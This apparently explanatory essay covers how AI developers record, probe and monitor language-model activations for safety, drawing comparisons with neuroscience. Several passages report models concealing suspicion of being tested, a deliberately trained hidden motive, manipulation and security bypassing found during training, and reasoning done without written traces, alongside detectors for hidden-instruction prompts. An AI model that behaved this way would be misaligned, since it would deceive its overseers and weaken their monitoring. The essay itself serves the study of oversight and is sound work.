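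Neuroscientists usually reduce noise by repeating an experiment and averaging the results. But an animal that sees the same picture twice is a little more tired or bored the second time, so averaging removes real changes along with the noise. A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one run to the next. If the rest of the setup stays the same, a researcher can change one word of the prompt and attribute every difference in the activations to that word.

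Gaps also matter more in brain recordings. Researchers can calculate the activations that Goodfire did not save, but they cannot use a recording of 1 percent of a mouse's neurons to calculate what the other 99 percent were doing.

In neuroscience, most of the information is lost before it reaches the instrument, so better storage would not recover it. Every value in a model is already in a chip's memory, so recording is limited by the expense of moving, storing and analysing those values.

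Analysis can be unreliable in both fields. Buccino and colleagues warn that small differences in software versions or settings can lead to widely different spike-sorting results. Similarly, Yeung got a mostly different set of SAE latents from identical activations by changing only the random seed.

### How much does a sample miss?

More complete recordings may add less than the number of neurons suggests, because neurons often vary together. Neuroscientists measure this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns the activity contains:

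D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction of the activity. If the λ values for three neurons are 5, 5 and 5, D is 3. If they are 7, 7 and 1, D is about 2.3, because most of the variation is in two directions.

Wang and colleagues found that D rose with sample size and then levelled off in random samples from their zebrafish recordings. The relative sizes of the λs stayed nearly the same, so a small random sample had roughly the same overall shape of activity as the whole recording. This similarity also appeared in mouse data from both microscopes and Neuropixels probes. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026) extrapolates from Neuropixels recordings to larger groups of neurons and likewise finds that D grows more slowly than the number of neurons, though this may not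 hold for every measure of dimensionality.

A sample of neurons can show the overall shape of activity without showing how the brain works. Two brains could have the same λs and compute different things, and a 1 percent sample will usually miss any particular neuron. These results suggest that, for some statistics, recording more neurons brings diminishing returns. Researchers have separately tested whether a complete recording would reveal the mechanism, using a system much simpler than a brain.

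### A chip recorded in full

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a computer chip that engineers already understood. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 main transistors and their connections, and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulator produces about 1.5 GB of data per second, nearly three times as much as six Quad Base probes.

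The three "behaviours" were the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Circuits called adders do the arithmetic. They are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The first analysis used the chip's wiring diagram. A program sorted the transistors by their connections and found several types in one region, although physically there is only one type.

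Next, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture, much as neuroscientists damage part of a brain to learn what it does. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. But 186 stopped only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs such as addition, which that game happened to need in order to start, but a researcher might conclude from this test that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

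Other methods were misleading in similar ways:

- Some transistors switched on more often at certain brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system prefer certain images. None of the examples that Jonas and Kording show had a direct role in setting the brightness.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms that looked much like brain waves. They were by-products of the computation.
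- A method that infers influence from whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's got some connections right. It found that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once and reduced their activity to six patterns. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but finding them did not explain how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods they had used would not be enough to understand a brain, even with unlimited data.

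### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording agree that brains are slower than processors, far more parallel and the product of evolution, and that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. They still see little reason to think the methods they tried on a chip would work better on a brain. They did not show that the methods fail on brains, and looking at what single units respond to may well suit brains better, since brain areas seem to be more specialised. But the chip was easier to study in most other respects, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and researchers can reach every part of it.

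The experiments were also narrow. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started them up. If it had repeated a single calculation instead, disabling transistors might have revealed the adder. Jonas and Kording accept this and say neuroscientists have the same problem, because they can rarely get an animal to use just one function of its brain. The study is better evidence against passive recording and crude damage than against well-designed experiments on a fully observed system.

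Jonas and Kording used mostly textbook methods, and the six patterns could capture only linear relationships. They thought newer methods might do somewhat better, particularly ones that look for a hierarchy of parts.

Some critics thought the result was already known. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, a post on the forum of the AI company Numenta, Subutai wrote that the weakness of current techniques had been "pretty obvious" to people there, and that the paper had no good answer about what to do instead. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that reactions were split when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, and that some listeners said they had had the same idea ten years earlier. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster calls the paper controversial.

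Biologists who study how genes control cells have applied this argument to their own field. *A dynamical perspective* (2024) compares their situation to the one Jonas and Kording described, in which researchers have many measurements but often no satisfying account of the mechanism. It recommends combining large-scale measurement with large-scale interventions, such as changing many genes and recording the effects.

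Interventions are easy in a language model. After training its SAE, Goodfire changed Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning by turning individual latents up or down while the model was reasoning. Such a test shows that a latent has an effect, which recording alone cannot show. It doesn't show what computation produced the latent, a limitation it shares with disabling a transistor.

Jonas and Kording wrote that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Researchers know that language models can add, and by 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced how one model does it. But after storing 110 PB of data on the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues still listed how Gemma 3 4B adds numbers as an open problem.

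## Which purposes need every activation, and which need only a few?

Most uses of activations don't require storing them. A monitor that checks a model's answers for signs of misuse can read a vector while it is still in the GPU's memory, compute a score from it, and let the next calculation overwrite it. Because the monitor doesn't copy vectors out, it avoids nearly all the data transfer and storage that a recording requires. It still does some arithmetic for every token, and the amount varies greatly between methods.

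### What it costs to read a vector

A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight and adds up the products, which takes two operations per number. Reading all 61 layers of Kimi K2 Thinking therefore takes

2 × 61 × 7,168 = 874,496 operations

per token. The model's own forward pass takes about 64 billion, or 73,000 times as many. The table compares probes with heavier methods. An SAE used for monitoring needs only its encoder, because nobody has to reconstruct the vector. The last row is for a copy of the model that writes 300 tokens about a single vector, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

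| What reads the activations | Operations per token | Compared with the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 14,336 | 1/4,500,000 |
| Linear probe, all 61 layers | 874,496 | 1/73,000 |
| SAE encoder with a million latents, one layer | 15 billion | About a quarter |
| SAE encoders with a million latents, all 61 layers | 917 billion | 14 times |
| Copy of the model that describes one vector | 19 trillion | 300 times |

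These counts probably understate the cost of a probe, because starting even a tiny calculation on a GPU takes time. But for a month of Google's traffic, a probe on every layer would add only about $42,000 to the $3.1 billion cost of running the model, while a month of cloud storage for the vectors it reads would cost $56 billion. Storing the probe's score for each token would take 2 bytes, less than the token's ID.

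### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published detailed results on such probes in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

The probes read one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model checking the same prompts. The table compares the probe the researchers selected for further tests with three Gemini models prompted to act as monitors. The last column is a weighted average over all the test sets, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

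| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed attacks, short prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 3.71% |

The probe did slightly worse overall than the two larger language models and better than the smallest, but no monitor was best on every test set.

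Because attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent can mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks. The probe would flag about 91 of them, along with roughly 7,000 harmless prompts. Developers therefore use a probe mainly to decide which prompts to examine more closely. When Kramár and colleagues sent only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars for most of these results overlap.

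One layer was enough for these probes, but they had to read every token. A simple linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of attacks in very long prompts, because a few telling tokens barely change such an average. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one:

score = max_t (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j)

Here v_j is the score for token *j*, α_j is a weight that the probe also computes from the activations, and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at token *t*. The selected probe missed 3 percent of the same attacks.

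It did this after training only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe on long prompts, which gave slightly better results (a weighted error of 2.38 percent) but cost 22 times as much. These prompts were up to a million tokens long, and their activations did not fit in the chips' memory. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the activations from a single million-token prompt would take up 14 GB at one layer.

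Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe trained on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 conversations in which people had deliberately tried to get such help. About 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and versions with fewer layers consistently did worse. The two companies used different models, topics and probe designs, so their results don't settle how many layers a monitor needs.

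The probe has to give a score at every token, but its training data has only one label per conversation, and a conversation that ends badly may start harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging the scores of the latest 16 tokens and weighting each position in the training loss by

w_t = e^(z_t / τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the average at token *t* and τ is a constant, here 1. Positions with low scores count for almost nothing, so training doesn't penalise the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless. When the probe is in use, a running average replaces the 16-token window. The server then has to remember only one number per conversation from one token to the next, even though the probe reads every layer.

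For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran a system built around such a probe on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users, which is called a shadow deployment. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. The system used 3.5 percent as much compute as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

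For conversations that reach the second stage, the final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier. Combining the two works well partly because they make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less than those of two text classifiers did, which suggests that activations contain evidence a monitor reading only the text misses.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also uses activation probes as a first screen and sends a random 5 percent of the activity that passes that screen for further review.

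### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only the property its developers chose before training it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that can reveal properties nobody specified in advance. Anthropic trains two copies of a model. One writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the information has to pass through ordinary text instead of a few active latents.

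Anthropic used the tool to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. In an evaluation of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions contained such signs 16 percent of the time, although Claude never mentioned suspecting a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, the figure was 26 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in real conversations. The tool also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

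The descriptions can be wrong. One listed "Wearing my white jacket" as a phrase in a text that didn't contain it. Researchers can catch an error like that by checking the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they used other methods to corroborate their main findings.

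In another test, an automated auditor had to uncover a motive that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. When it had no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the tool and less than 3 percent without it.

Describing a single vector takes hundreds of tokens. If each description is 300 tokens long, describing one layer's vector for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 300,000 tokens. Anthropic calls it impractical to do this for every token of a long transcript, or for large-scale monitoring during training.

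Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless sees a growing need for monitors that read activations directly. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will learn less and less from a log of a model's text about why it acted as it did.

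Lindsey's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. This goal comes closest to requiring every activation, at least for the texts under study. The team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of the groups most likely to want a complete record have therefore turned towards questions they can often answer with a partial one.

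### The case for keeping more

Rare events are a good reason to keep more than a small sample. If a developer keeps a random share q of all conversations, and some behaviour occurs in k of them, the chance of keeping at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A 1 percent sample has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of ten occurrences of a behaviour. The behaviour would have to occur about 300 times for the chance to reach 95 percent. With a 5 percent sample, 59 occurrences would be enough, but a developer may want to detect a dangerous behaviour before it has happened that many times.

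Probes help only if someone has already thought of the behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a broader search. During training, an automated system flagged transcripts in which SAE latents had values in the top 1 percent. This led researchers to cases where the model had manipulated others or bypassed security. In one case, a latent associated with guilt and shame was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. With an archive of activations, researchers could run the same kind of search on old conversations whenever they trained a better SAE.

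A narrow record can also leave out the relevant part of the network. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniLens, which reads six places in every layer. Like the logit lens, each of its lenses translates an activation into a prediction of the next token, but it first adjusts the activation with a learned matrix. For a model with a width of 8,192, a full matrix has about 67 million weights. OmniLens instead uses two thin matrices with about 1 million weights in total, which made it practical to train 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B.

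The researchers used the lenses to study toxic language in a model with 8 billion weights. They measured how often toxic words appeared in the predictions at each place in the model. Then they subtracted a direction associated with toxicity at each place and measured how much less toxic the output became. Earlier work had looked only at attention heads.

The outputs of the feed-forward blocks showed the least toxicity, but changing them reduced toxic output the most. Changing the inputs to the same blocks made the output more toxic, even though those inputs showed a lot of toxicity. Across the six kinds of places, the correlation between the toxicity a place showed and the effect of changing it was −0.43.

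With only six items to rank, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation at least this negative about one time in five. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two usually point in opposite directions, but better evidence that they can differ. The best place to intervene in GPT-2 was also outside the attention heads, though not in the same place as in the larger model. A researcher who had recorded only attention heads would have missed it in both models.

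Some signals also extend over many layers. Pettyjohn and colleagues built detectors that find prompts containing hidden instructions by comparing a model's predictions at each layer with those for normal prompts. Averaged over five tasks, the detectors scored a prompt with hidden instructions higher than a normal one 99.7 percent of the time. On two harder tasks with the 70-billion-weight model, this fell to 80 and 67 percent, compared with 68 and 56 percent for the logit lens.

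### Sampling and rerunning

None of this requires recording every site for every token. To find out which parts of a network matter for toxic language, researchers need many sites but can use limited text. Saving all 482 sites in Llama 3.3 70B would take about 24 PB for 3 billion tokens, but only 79 TB for 10 million. Running the lenses alongside the model removes the need to save the vectors at all.

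With the same design, running lenses everywhere in Kimi K2 Thinking on all traffic would take about 13 times as much computation as the model's forward pass. It would need 368 lenses, and each would compute a score for all 160,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

To find rare events, a developer can use a probe to flag suspicious conversations and randomly sample the rest, which gives some chance of catching what the probe missed. Sampling whole conversations is better than sampling scattered tokens, since the evidence may be in a run of only a few tokens.

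Lindsey writes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If the developer has kept the text, it can recompute the activations later. Recomputing the residual stream at all layers for a 100,000-token session on Kimi K2 Thinking would cost about ten cents. The small rounding differences in a rerun would rarely matter for an existing probe.

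Rerunning the model looks less attractive for a company that wants to search all its agents' activity repeatedly. One day's tokens from Google's internal developer tools total about 3 trillion. Rerunning them on Kimi K2 Thinking would cost about $2.9 million, while storing one layer of the residual stream for them would cost about $860,000 a month in the cloud, or roughly a tenth of that on the company's own disks. If the company tested a new probe on the whole set every month, storing that layer would be cheaper. Storing all 61 layers would cost about $52 million a month in the cloud, so rerunning would be cheaper unless the company did it at least 18 times a month.

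A record of one layer for every token is therefore the most plausible large archive. Its main weakness is that somebody has to choose the layer in advance, and OmniLens shows that this choice could easily be wrong.

### When the text or the weights are gone

A company that has promised to delete a customer's conversations cannot recompute their activations once the text is gone. It probably couldn't keep saved activations either, because privacy rules that cover the text would presumably cover them too. The first vector for each token is a row of the embedding table, so anyone with the weights can look up the token. Vectors from later layers can also be revealing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the conversation.

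Developers already limit the user data they study. Google DeepMind removed personal information from the user traffic in its probe experiments. Anthropic's comparison between tests and real conversations used only data from people who had allowed the company to train on it. Once a developer deletes a conversation, it may have little left beyond the results of checks it chose in advance, such as probe scores. Keeping a random sample doesn't solve this problem, because the developer has to delete the sampled conversations too.

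An investigator who lacks part of an agent's input cannot recompute its activations correctly, and sometimes no single company has all the text. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check customers' identities and credit histories. The record of what the agents did is spread over several organisations that don't share their data. Srikumar and Nguyen also say that keeping and processing complete logs would be impractically expensive. Text takes so little space that most of this cost is probably in collecting and processing it.

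Recomputing activations also requires the exact weights that produced them. A company can easily keep the weights of a model it has released and later retired. The weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, take up about 594 GB in the mostly 4-bit format Moonshot released, and storing them in the cloud would cost about $12 a month. During training, however, the weights change at every step, and a developer is unlikely to save every version.

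Those 594 GB would hold the residual stream at all 61 layers for about 680,000 tokens. Suppose a monitor flags ten transcripts of 10,000 tokens each during training. Saving all their residual stream vectors immediately would take 87 GB, about 15 percent of the space needed to save that version of the model in the same format. Storing activations would therefore keep the evidence in less space than saving the model, provided that the monitor flags the transcripts before the weights change.
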